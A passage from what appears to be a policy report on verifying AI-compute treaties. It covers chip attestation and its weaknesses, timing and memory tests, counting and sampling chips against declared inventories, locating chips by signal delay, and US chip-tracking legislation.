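Suppose a chip is drawing 650 watts. A sensor measures the current and voltage, and the chip's firmware converts them into watts. A driver on the server's main processor requests the figure, a monitoring program stores it, and the management network carries it to the inspector. If someone changes the number at any of these points, every later stage passes on the false value, so the inspector can trust the reading only if they can trust all the software that handles it.

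Signing each reading close to the sensor would remove most of these weak points. If the chip's firmware signed the readings, software further along could withhold them but not alter them undetected. The inspector would then have to worry only about the sensor and the chip's firmware.

Current chips don't offer this for records of use. Saleh K. Monfared and colleagues note that the H100 has no sealed log, and that anyone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Some of those counters record the number of operations, which is the quantity a treaty would limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs for metering computation on the chip and judges the existing counters the weakest against a hostile operator, since Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them. The stronger designs need more research, so for now the best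 check on the chips' figures is an external power meter that the operator doesn't control.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Attestation relies on digital signatures, which use a pair of keys. The owner of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one.

It also relies on two processes that take place as a device starts. In secure boot, each stage of the firmware checks the signature on the next stage and refuses to run it if the signature is invalid. In measured boot, each stage calculates a hash of the next one and adds it to a protected record. A common design combines the hashes like this:

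new record = H(old record, H(next stage))

H is the hash function. Software can add to the record but can't set it to a value of its choice. If one altered stage runs, the final value will be wrong, and only a restart can clear the record.

On an H100, the whole sequence goes roughly as follows:

1. During manufacture, the factory burns a unique private key into fuses on the chip. According to Gu and colleagues, the evidence suggests that only one of the chip's security processors can read it.
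2. When the chip starts, another security processor checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware that manages the rest of the chip, then launches it.
3. The chip records hashes of the firmware it has loaded.
4. The inspector sends a random number that nobody has used before.
5. The chip puts that number and the hashes in a report, and signs it with a key derived from its permanent identity.
6. The inspector checks the signature, follows a chain of certificates back to Nvidia, confirms the random number, and compares the hashes with a list of known-good values.

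The random number prevents the operator from saving a report on a day when the firmware was genuine and sending it again later.

The known-good values normally come from the chip's maker, so they don't help an inspector who distrusts the maker. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector and operator could instead simulate a compliant start-up together, on a machine that protects both sides' secrets, and record the resulting hashes.

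Attestation is also part of confidential computing, a set of hardware features that keep a customer's data and programs hidden from the machine's owner. Gu and colleagues could protect only one GPU at a time on their eight-GPU H100 server, which would make the technology a poor fit for large training runs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a version for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips that removes part of this limit by also encrypting the links between GPUs.

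Because of that encryption, inspectors who tap those links could measure the amount and timing of the traffic but could not read it. Baker and colleagues suggest either releasing the keys to machines that the operator supervises or leaving confidential computing off in normal use and testing it on a small part of the site.

### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report shows that a chip with a certified key started with a particular firmware version, if the key is still secret and the hardware works as described. All 4,096 chips at the example site could return valid reports during a forbidden training run, because the same firmware runs both training and inference.

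The signature shows who approved the firmware, but a maker could sign firmware that contains a backdoor, meaning a hidden way to access or control the device. Ruling that out requires reviewing the code. Most of the code behind Nvidia's confidential computing is secret, so Gu and colleagues had to infer what each security processor does from the messages passing in and out. Nvidia's presentations and patents differ on which processor produces the attestation report. The researchers consider the difference unimportant for security because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip, but it would matter to an inspector deciding which part to examine under a microscope.

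The earliest firmware also helps produce the report on itself, so a malicious version could return the hash of a genuine one. Baker and colleagues expect attestation to catch less sophisticated tampering, but think inspectors may have to examine the memory that holds the earliest firmware to catch the rest.

Time is another gap. The report describes what the chip loaded at start-up, and the operator might restart the chip with different firmware once the inspector has finished. Baker and colleagues list several remedies:

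- firmware that makes it impractical to switch secure boot off
- a hardware counter that increases whenever the chip runs without approved firmware, and never decreases
- challenges at random times, with a deadline too short for the chip to restart
- an electricity meter that shows whether the chip ran continuously

The counter would have to be large, because a 32-bit counter that increased on every clock cycle, at 1.7 billion cycles a second, would return to zero after 2.5 seconds. A 64-bit counter would last about 340 years. Random challenges require a live connection to each chip, which may conflict with a rule that keeps the site's machines off outside networks.

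The report also does not cover the sensors. Genuine firmware will pass on a false reading if someone has altered the sensor or its wiring.

Baker and colleagues describe a more ambitious system that would also check what the work was for. The operator would declare the model and data for each job, and trusted software on the chips would sign a certificate of what the chips did. Each chip would keep a secure count of its certificates, so the operator couldn't delete one unnoticed. But the software would have to identify the real model and data even if the operator had written the code to disguise them, and nobody has solved that problem.

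### Attacks that the makers exclude

On 28 October 2025, Intel and AMD published notices about research from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. SecurityWeek reports that someone with physical access to a server could obtain attestation keys and use them to run AI work without the protections that Nvidia's confidential computing is supposed to guarantee.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the finding applies to several recent generations of its server processors, and says such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and announces no plans for a fix.

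The makers' position is defensible for a company that rents servers from a reputable cloud provider, which has little reason to attack its customers and a lot to lose if they find out. In a treaty inspection, however, the operator normally has physical access to the servers. A maker can revoke a stolen key once it learns of the theft, but an operator that extracted a key from its own server would have no reason to tell anyone.

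Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware. More encouragingly, they note that people used to break the secure boot on iPhones regularly, but publicly known methods now work only on phones with software several years old. Fixing AI chips could be much more expensive, because no update can repair a flaw in their permanent start-up code. At $30,000 per chip, replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, and replacing the 4,096 chips at the example site would cost about $123 million.

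An inspector would learn more from a failed report than from a valid one, because a wrong hash shows that something has changed and needs an explanation. The hash would be correct if nothing had changed, but also if the operator had found a way round the check.

### Examining the firmware on site

During a visit, an inspector would compare what the devices report with the maker's records, the operator's records and other devices of the same type.

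| What the inspector checks | What it should match | What needs an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware versions and hashes | The known-good list and identical parts elsewhere on the site | One server in 512 with a different hash |
| Signing certificates | The maker's current production certificates | A test, expired or withdrawn certificate |
| Debug settings | Locked on every machine in service | A chip whose internal state staff can still read or change |
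| Security settings | The settings recorded at the last visit | A feature that was off between visits |
| Restart counters | The maintenance log and power records | Restarts missing from the log |
| Update history | The updates that the operator announced | An unannounced update, or a return to an older version |

Checking firmware at the example site would require automation. With one network card per chip and six power supplies per server, the site would have 12,288 copies to check: 4,096 each for the AI chips and network cards, 3,072 for the power supplies, and 512 each for the main boards and management controllers. Software can group identical parts by firmware hash, leaving a short list of exceptions. Most will have ordinary causes. For example, a replacement part may arrive with newer firmware, or an operator may take weeks to update hundreds of servers.

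A valid signature doesn't prove that the firmware's reports are true, because an old version can be validly signed and still contain a flaw that the maker has since fixed. An inspector should check that the version is current and ask why any machine has gone back to an earlier one.

Restarts are useful evidence because changes to low-level settings often require them. On the H100, switching confidential computing on or off takes effect only after the next reset. Suppose the management controller's log shows three restarts of a server in a quarter, but each of its chips has counted 11. Someone could have used the eight unlogged restarts to load different firmware or change a setting. A restart also interrupts the chips' work, so the rack's power record may show when each one happened.

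If a discrepancy remains, the inspector can ask to read the firmware directly from the chip that stores it, using the inspector's own equipment, and compare its hash with the one in the device's report. A mismatch would be much more serious than an old version number. The examination reveals little about the operator's business, since hashes of standard firmware contain nothing about models or customers, so it should be easier to negotiate than access to training logs.

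### Taking chips apart

Permanent start-up code and the chip's circuits are harder to check, and a laboratory may have to destroy the chip to examine them. In a process called delayering, technicians remove one layer at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. They then have to check whether the layout matches the design the maker disclosed, whether it corresponds to the circuit the maker described, and whether that circuit contains a backdoor. According to Baker and colleagues, reliably matching a scanned layout to its design description is an open research problem.

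A modern chip can have up to 100 layers with features a few nanometres wide, so a complete examination would be slow. Baker and colleagues suggest examining only the security module, or using a separate chip for each layer so technicians can work on all the layers at once. One hundred chips at $30,000 each would cost about $3 million.

The number of chips to sample depends on how many the operator has altered. The table assumes that the operator altered every chip in the covert run, that the inspector chooses chips at random, and that the laboratory recognises any alteration.

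| Covert run at the example site | Chips altered, of 4,096 | Chips to examine for a 95% chance of detection | Value of the chips destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | 3,215 | 2 | $60,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP in a year | 793 | 14 | $420,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP in 90 days | 320 | 37 | $1.1 million |
| 10^23 FLOP in about three months | 32 | 365 | $11 million |

Sampling is practical for the larger runs. For the smallest, it would destroy 9% of the site's chips, which no operator is likely to accept. An inspector looking for a backdoor that the maker put in every chip needs far fewer samples, because any chip will contain it, but recognising the backdoor is difficult.

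Laboratory work can also reveal false specifications. If a maker understated a chip's speed by half, the 90-day run at the example site would need about 1,600 chips instead of 3,215, and every calculation based on the declared speed would be wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known chips for an approximate check, and scanning the circuits for a precise check.

### Tests that don't rely on trusted firmware

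Monfared and colleagues designed timing tests in which the inspector sends the chip a task, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If the chip is also doing other work, the answer should arrive late. The researchers tested four kinds of task on two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the older T4.

The first task is to find an input whose hash falls below a chosen value. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chip needs 1/p attempts on average. The time varies widely by chance, so the inspector needs many rounds. The second task is to square a very large number repeatedly. Each step needs the result of the one before, so the chip can't speed up a single calculation by running parts of it in parallel. Its timings also vary much less.

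Neither task uses the units that do most of the arithmetic in AI, so the researchers built a third task from large matrix multiplications. On the H100, the matrices had 32,768 rows and columns. One multiplication requires about 7 × 10^13 operations, which the chip completes in less than a fifth of a second at 40% utilisation. The task took longer when a language model was running on the same chip, and larger models caused longer delays.

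The fourth task tests memory. The inspector fills 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a hash that the chip can calculate only by reading that data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for something else, the chip has to fetch it over a slower link. In the tests, this delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, which made it easy to tell whether the data had been moved. One workload detected this way was a language model with 72 billion parameters, which was too large to fit beside the data.

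The first three of the four tests keep the chip working, which uses extra electricity and slows the service to customers, especially during the hash search and the repeated squaring. The fourth, the memory test, uses almost no extra power but takes up three-quarters of the memory. It would therefore suit chips that the operator claims are idle, since filling their memory would barely inconvenience an honest operator.

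It might also help with working chips. If 128 chips share the 290-billion-parameter model from the previous section, the parameters take up about 4.5 gigabytes per chip for inference. Training takes about 36 gigabytes per chip before counting intermediate results, so only inference would fit in the remaining 20 gigabytes. But an operator could spread the data structures used in training over more chips, so passing the test would not rule out training.

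Monfared and colleagues did not set thresholds or measure error rates, so an inspector can't yet say how often the tests would wrongly flag an honest operator. The tests also don't prove what a chip has computed. Another chip of the same model could respond in its place, because the rounding differences used as a fingerprint identify a chip's model but not the individual chip. Challenging all 4,096 chips at the same time would make substitution expensive, since the operator would need a spare for every chip it wanted to conceal.

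### Who trusts the maker

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors. Neither side could settle the question with a signed report from the chip, because the report's validity depends on Nvidia's own key.

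Whom a treaty inspector distrusted would depend on the nationalities of the inspector, the site's operator and the chipmaker. An American inspector at a Chinese site with Nvidia chips would probably trust the chipmaker and suspect the operator, while the operator might suspect the chipmaker. A Chinese inspector at an American site with the same chips would have reason to distrust both, since both answer to the American government. An American inspector would have the same problem at a Chinese site with Huawei chips. Attestation in its present form would therefore serve one side better than the other, making it a poor basis for an agreement between equals.

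Baker and colleagues found that cooperation between the operator and the maker is unfamiliar to many security experts, who usually assume that at least one company in the chain is honest. The researchers suggest moving the authority to approve firmware from the maker to an inspector whom both sides choose, and revoking the maker's old keys. Publishing the security module's design would also let both sides look for backdoors. The inspector would still have to confirm that the published module really controls the chip and isn't a decoy.

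Whoever approves the firmware gains power over the machines, and some proposals would use that power. In one, a chip would slow down or stop unless it regularly received a new licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the concentration of such power in a few chip-producing states as a major political obstacle, and discusses proposals that would require approval from a majority or all of a group of governments. Baker and colleagues offer a milder version in which certain chips belonging to the inspected state issue the licences and the inspector monitors those chips, learning about every licence but unable to refuse one.

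The alternative is to put the monitoring in separate devices. An external power meter or network tap can be far simpler than an AI chip, both sides can examine it before installation, and a flaw in it can be fixed without replacing the chips. It reveals less about the computation, but for the near future it is probably the better investment.

### Tamper-evident or tamper-proof

A tamper-proof device prevents interference, for example by erasing its keys when someone opens it. A tamper-evident device allows interference but leaves a trace, such as a broken seal. Baker and colleagues treat tamper evidence as the minimum for secure boot in a treaty, and propose that inspectors check a random sample of chips for such traces.

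*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for this lower standard and divides potential cheats into three groups. Companies trying to avoid fees or reporting rules would mostly attack the software, and properly enforced secure boot could stop many of them. Well-funded private groups could attack some chips physically. A state with a specialised laboratory could open and alter almost any chip, but altering thousands one at a time would be implausibly expensive. The paper considers a backdoor added during design or manufacture the more serious threat from a state, because it would reach every chip in a production run.

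Seals on servers help against an operator who tampers with chips, but not against a backdoor already in the chip when it arrives. The standard seems reasonable for guarding against tampering after delivery. The paper compares it to nuclear inspection, which aims to ensure that interference leaves evidence.

The case for tamper-proofing is strongest at hidden sites, where no inspector checks the seals. Chips that blocked forbidden work, and that nobody could modify, would enforce the treaty wherever they were, but nobody yet knows how to build them to that standard. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report based on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, lists protection against attackers with state resources as an open challenge. Even for less demanding on-chip mechanisms, *Hardware-Level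 Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

Broken seals would expose a violation whenever an inspector found them, but they would help stop a training run only if found before it ended. The example site could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in 71 days, so an inspector who checked the seals once a quarter might find them broken after the operator had trained the model. Under the MIRI draft's lower limits, a forbidden run could take the site a week or less, so the seals would need cameras or electronic sensors that raise an alarm immediately.

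## Counting chips, identifying them and confirming where they are

Every method so far assumes that the example site still holds the 4,096 chips its operator declared. If the operator has moved 200 of them to a warehouse across town, the meters and taps at the declared site can't monitor those chips. An inspector needs a record of where each chip is, a physical count to check it, and a way to detect chips that move between visits.

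### The material balance

Nuclear inspectors keep an account of this kind, a material balance, for uranium and plutonium. The operator adds arrivals to the opening stock and subtracts departures, which gives the stock that should be there. The inspector compares that figure with a count:

missing = opening stock + arrivals − departures − counted stock

The nuclear term for the result is "material unaccounted for". According to *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (2016), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses this figure and its own measurements to look for diversion, which means moving material away from its declared use.

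Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. Inspectors have to measure plutonium powders and liquids, and every measurement has some error, so the measured amount seldom matches the recorded amount exactly. Finished chips can be counted exactly and have serial numbers, so any mismatch with the records has a definite cause that someone can trace.

The factory is the exception because it prints many chips on one silicon wafer, cuts them apart and throws away those that fail. If a wafer has room for 60 chips, 500 wafers give 24,000 working chips at a success rate of 80% and 21,000 at 70%. A factory that achieved 80% but reported 70% could keep 3,000 chips out of the account, nearly enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. An inspector can check the reported rate against purchases of high-bandwidth memory, since the packaging plant joins a fixed number of memory stacks to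 each chip of a given model and two or three companies make most of the supply. Inspectors could also watch production directly. Scher and Thiergart note that fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips.

### A ledger with a gap

After packaging, the chips go to server makers, then to distributors and data centres. Some later go to repair shops and are then returned to service or scrapped. This invented ledger covers one chip model in one country for a quarter.

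| Holder | Opening stock | Arrivals | Departures | Stock by the books | Counted | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging plant | 2,000 | 20,000 | 19,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Server makers | 4,000 | 19,000 | 18,000 | 5,000 | 4,960 | 40 |
| Distributors | 1,500 | 18,000 | 17,200 | 2,300 | 1,540 | 760 |
| Data centres | 60,000 | 17,650 | 600 | 77,050 | 76,950 | 100 |
| Repair shops | 300 | 600 | 570 | 330 | 330 | 0 |

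The data centres received 17,200 new chips and 450 repaired ones. The repair shops also sent 120 chips to be destroyed. Each holder's departures should match the next holder's arrivals, and here they do. But the books list 87,680 chips and the inspectors found 86,780, so 900 are missing.

Most gaps of this kind will have a dull explanation, and the inspector has to check each one before suspecting anybody.

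| Explanation offered | Chips | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Server makers broke them during assembly | 40 | The broken chips, or proof of their destruction |
| Data centres keep them as spares in a storeroom that the count missed | 100 | A count of the storeroom |
| They had left the distributor, whose books list them until delivery | 300 | The same serial numbers at the buyer's site a week later |
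| A distributor resold them and has not yet recorded the sale | 140 | The buyer's records and a visit to the buyer |
| No explanation | 320 | |

The last 320 chips are only 0.4% of the stock, but they are enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, which the MIRI draft would ban. Under a limit of 10^25, an operator would have to keep about 3,200 chips, or 3.7% of the stock, out of the count to finish a run in the same time. A low limit therefore requires much more accurate bookkeeping. Under the MIRI draft, an inspector who accepted a few hundred "spares" without seeing them could miss enough chips for a banned run.

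Counting every holder's chips on the same day reduces discrepancies caused by timing. Comparing serial numbers as well as totals matters even more, because a distributor could replace 320 missing chips with 320 older ones and the totals would still agree. Investigators can also use the missing serial numbers to look up where each chip was last recorded and start there.

### Chips sold before the agreement

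The opening stock is the least reliable number in the ledger, because balancing the ledger reveals only changes after the first count. An operator that left 3,215 chips out of its first declaration could submit accounts that balance every quarter and still have enough chips for the forbidden run.

Nobody has the records to rule this out. Scher and Thiergart estimate that millions of AI chips already exist, and they know of no central register. A chip's maker usually knows the first buyer, but the chip is harder to trace after that. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, told AI Frontiers for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency responsible for export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after their first export.

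Even the record of the first sale may name the wrong owner, so an inspector with an exact factory count could still be wrong about who has the chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* repeats an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

Estimates of later diversion vary with who makes them, and neither of the two given here comes from a count of chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for a tracking law, estimates that 140,000 advanced chips were diverted to China in 2024. If they were all as fast as an H100, they could complete more than 40 training runs of 10^25 FLOP at the same time within 90 days. Nvidia said the diversion uncovered by authorities and journalists was insignificant, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en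 privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

An inspectorate would have to reconstruct the opening stock of chips from the makers' sales records. Using serial numbers, it would then need to account for each chip that a maker sold but no state declared, starting with the newest chips and the largest orders. Undeclared chips matter less as they fail or become too slow to be worth running, but that takes years, long after a forbidden training run lasting months could have finished. Missing chips are also hard to find by searching because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, AI chips are difficult to distinguish from other computers at a distance and have no equivalent of the radiation that can reveal nuclear material.

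### Counting chips on site

A count at the example site could follow the order of a nuclear one:

1. The operator hands over a list of all 512 servers, with the position of each and the serial numbers and public keys of its chips.
2. The inspectors seal the loading doors, or watch them by camera, so that nobody can move a server from an uncounted hall to a counted one or the other way round.
3. They count every server, including those in storerooms and on repair benches.
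4. A random number generator picks the servers to examine.
5. The operator's staff switch on each chosen server and disconnect it from the network. The inspectors send each chip a new random number, check the signed replies, and run a timed calculation on all eight chips at once.
6. Staff open the server, and the inspectors compare its contents with the list.
7. The inspectors close the case with a numbered seal.

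The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2001 edition) describes the first steps similarly. The operator's list is the basis of the count, and inspectors must choose items with random numbers, "not by haphazard or subjective means". An experienced inspector who wants to check a server that looks odd can examine it as an extra, but the error rate calculated below holds only for servers chosen at random.

A serial number on a label is weak evidence of a chip's identity, because anyone can print a label or move it to another machine. A number that software reads from the chip is better, though altered firmware could report a false one. A reply signed with the chip's private key is better still, because the key should exist only on that chip. Disconnecting the server from the network prevents a chip elsewhere from signing in place of a missing one. The timed calculation guards against a key copied into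 a cheaper device, which could sign the reply but would be too slow at the arithmetic.

A server without power can't sign or calculate anything, and its case looks the same whether it holds eight chips or none. Smugglers have already used dummy servers to satisfy auditors. If the operator says a machine is broken, the inspector should open it, seal it and come back later, listing its chips as unconfirmed in the meantime.

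Nuclear Engineering International describes three levels of checks in nuclear inspections. Inspectors count items to find missing ones, weigh them and measure their radiation to find items with some material removed, and use laboratory analysis to find small differences. The equivalents for chips are counting the cases, testing the chips inside them, and taking a few chips apart in a laboratory. Each step costs more than the last, so inspectors apply it to fewer items.

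Seals and cameras save the inspector from repeating these checks at every visit. If the seal on a server is intact and the camera has recorded continuously, the last count still holds. The IAEA uses these devices to supplement its accounts, not replace them, and recounts an area if surveillance there fails. Staff at a data centre would have to break seals regularly to replace failed parts, so a camera covering the repair bench may be more useful than one covering the front door. The operator would need to log each seal it broke and keep the old part for the inspector.

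### How many servers to examine

A computer can read the keys of all 4,096 chips in a few minutes, but people have to disconnect, test and open the servers, so inspectors examine only a sample. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, by Krieger and Burr, who both worked at the IAEA, describes how the agency judges its samples. The IAEA calculates the probability of finding at least one defective item if the operator has falsified enough items to obtain a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. Its formula for the sample size uses an approximation of that probability.

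The usual approximation in safeguards work is:

n ≈ N × (1 − b^(1/d))

N is the number of items, d the number falsified, b the accepted chance of missing every falsified one, and n the number to examine. Each falsified item goes unexamined with probability 1 − n/N, so the chance of missing all d is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula.

Suppose the operator of the example site has replaced 25 of its 512 servers with substitutes and moved the real ones elsewhere, and the inspector accepts a 5% chance of missing all 25. The 25th root of 0.05 is 0.887, so n, the number of servers to check, is 512 × 0.113, or about 58. An exact calculation gives 57, so the approximation is off by only one server here.

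| Servers substituted | What their chips could do elsewhere | Servers to examine for a 5% chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 402 | 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | 4 |
| 100 | 10^25 FLOP in a year | 16 |
| 40 | 10^24 FLOP in 90 days | 37 |
| 25 | 10^24 FLOP in about five months | 58 |
| 4 | 10^23 FLOP in about three months | 270 |
| 2 | 10^23 FLOP in about six months | 398 |

Negotiators would have to agree on the equivalent of a significant quantity for chips, and that choice would largely determine the inspector's workload. At 3,215 chips, the number needed to complete a 10^25 FLOP run in 90 days, a team could finish the sample in a morning. At 16 chips, the MIRI draft's registration threshold, the team would have to open more than three-quarters of the site.

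As with re-run records, inspectors need a larger sample if their test sometimes passes a false item. If it detects only 80% of false servers, they need to check about 73 servers instead of 58. The formula also assumes that the operator can't predict which servers the inspectors will choose, or swap servers after the draw, so the movement ban comes first.

Another assumption is that all the items are alike. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, looked at what happens when nuclear items differ in weight, and observed that the assumption is rarely quite true. The same problem would arise at a site with both eight-chip servers and 72-chip racks, because one missing rack would mean as many missing chips as nine missing servers. The inspector would do better to sample the two kinds separately.

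An operator might also remove a few chips from each of many servers instead of taking whole servers. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, describe how the IAEA calculates the probability of detection across a range of such scenarios. At the example site, an operator could take 200 chips by removing 25 whole servers or one chip from each of 200 servers. In the second case, examining eight servers would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding a missing chip, but only if they tested all eight chips in each. Checking only that the servers switched on would not reveal the missing chips.

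### Measuring distance by signal delay

A chip count is accurate on the day of the inspection. Between visits, an inspector could check chips' locations remotely by timing their replies to a signal. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, explains the method. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the landmark checks the signature and the time taken. Because no signal travels faster than light, that time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

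Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

maximum distance in kilometres = round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2 × 200

A round trip of 1 millisecond between a landmark and a chip puts the chip within 100 kilometres of that landmark. Replies to several landmarks give a circle around each one, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. With landmarks close by in every direction, the best published algorithms have a median error under 10 kilometres.

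An operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive early. Adding 2 milliseconds to that reply would raise the chip's maximum possible distance from 100 to 300 kilometres. Dorsey (2026) points out in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that added delay looks suspicious because it widens the area where a chip might be. So a fast reply proves that the chip is near, and a slow one gives the inspector a reason to ask questions without proving where the chip is.

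This asymmetry makes measuring delay preferable to satellite positioning. IAPS cites an attack on GPS that cost researchers about $200, and GPS signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre.

The 100-kilometre figure holds only under certain conditions:

- the chip's private key has never left the chip
- the landmark is where the inspector thinks it is, and nobody has tampered with it
- the signal travels no faster than light in ordinary fibre
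- someone has switched the chip on and connected it to a network

The key is the most serious weakness, because an operator who extracted it could make a device at the declared address respond in place of a chip in another country. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure enough against a state, and the physical attacks on server processors in 2025 support this view. One remedy they discuss is to add a small, secure processor beside each chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone opens it. They estimate that development would take one or two years, and production and fitting another year. Inspectors would need physical access to every existing chip once.

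Radio and satellite links can be faster than fibre. An inspector could allow for this by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the fastest speed possible, so a round trip of 1 millisecond would mean the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. But ordinary connections are much slower than light, so the test would fail to confirm the location of many chips that are where their owners say they are. After some trials with real delays, IAPS guessed that this might happen more than half the time. In one of its examples, a message from Moscow to New York passed through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and covered 11,050 kilometres instead of the direct 7,500.

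Inspectors can calibrate the method to typical internet delays, but that weakens the guarantee, because a chip on a private, direct cable would reply faster than is typical and seem closer than it is. Even without calibration, locations near a border are hard to confirm. Gdańsk in Poland is about 100 kilometres from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a 1-millisecond reply to a landmark in Gdańsk would not show which country the chip was in.

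The larger problem for a treaty inspector is that the operator could hide servers without moving them across a border. If the 25 missing servers were in a warehouse 30 kilometres from the example site, their replies would probably look normal. The inspector could put a landmark inside the building, where a round trip of 0.01 milliseconds would mean a distance of at most 1 kilometre. But the time a chip takes to sign its reply also counts as travel time, and a signature that takes 1 millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. The inspector could subtract a standard signing time, but would then have to be sure that no chip could sign faster.

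An inspector can also learn little about a chip's use from its location. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The example supports combining tracking with the checks on power, logs and traffic more than it supports Hoefer's conclusion that chips should not be tracked at all. Those checks depend on tracking because they cover only chips the inspector has already located.

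### Visits, video and delay compared

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), also published by IAPS, compares the methods the United States could be using within about a year to check a chip's location.

| Method | Strength | Weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Effective | Takes many staff and costs a lot | Exports with a high risk of diversion |
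| Video tour directed by an auditor | Cheaper than a visit | Easier to stage, or to fake with AI-generated video | Following up an anomaly |
| Signal delay | Near-real-time results at low cost | Little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse | First check on chips in use |

Avellar suggests running delay checks all the time and following up anomalies with a video tour or a visit, in large part because of cost. Her report describes the Bureau of Industry and Security as short of money and using outdated technology, and proposes that exporters or accredited auditors do much of the checking. IAPS's earlier paper estimated that a delay system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

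She expects the methods to be useful for international AI agreements too, but the order of priority would probably change. Most smugglers want to avoid attention, so a cheap check that raises their risk is worth having. IAPS's earlier paper puts treaty verification in a harder class, where the opponent has large resources and may not mind being caught, and only provably secure technology, which nobody has yet, would do. In a treaty, inspectors would have to rely mainly on the on-site count and use delay checks to decide which site to visit first. Video is the weakest method here, since a state could stage a convincing tour of a hall full of servers, and the inspector could not disconnect or open one. It might still help between visits if the inspectors own the cameras.

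### The American tracking law and Nvidia's software

US law does not yet require location checks, but it may soon. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). At the start of December 2026, the sponsors won the last lawmaker's consent they needed to include the act in the final version of the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

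The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for tracking the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad or for monitoring the inventory. That wording may not lead to delay checks. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted periodic audits at the buyer's site, written certifications by an American company that controls the chips, or timed replies to a landmark. An audit can involve actually counting the chips, but a certification relies on the word of the company that signs it.

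The industry has disagreed about whether the technology works. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 as untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, but had put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account, according to Infobae, which retells it from MIT Technology Review.

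In December 2025, Nvidia presented software, now named Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips and estimates the chips' location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that customers could choose whether to install it, which limited its use against smugglers. By May 2026 the software was free for the three latest generations of data-centre chips, as Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports.

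On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the software compulsory for some specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States. Its chief executive was about to face questions from senators over chips that had reached China. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the results will be available for Commerce Department audits and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The software then covered more than 100,000 of the millions of chips in existence.

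CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register, describes how each chip sends Nvidia readings, including network delay, signed with a certificate installed during manufacture. An export authority that trusts Nvidia can use this system unchanged. In a treaty between the United States and China, it would raise the same objection as attestation, because one side's company would also run the landmarks and interpret the results. Each side would need its own landmarks and access to the same signed replies.

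The act would help officials find a diverted chip but give them no way to switch it off. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and would have to verify that licence before connecting.

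## Procurement records and the signs of fraud

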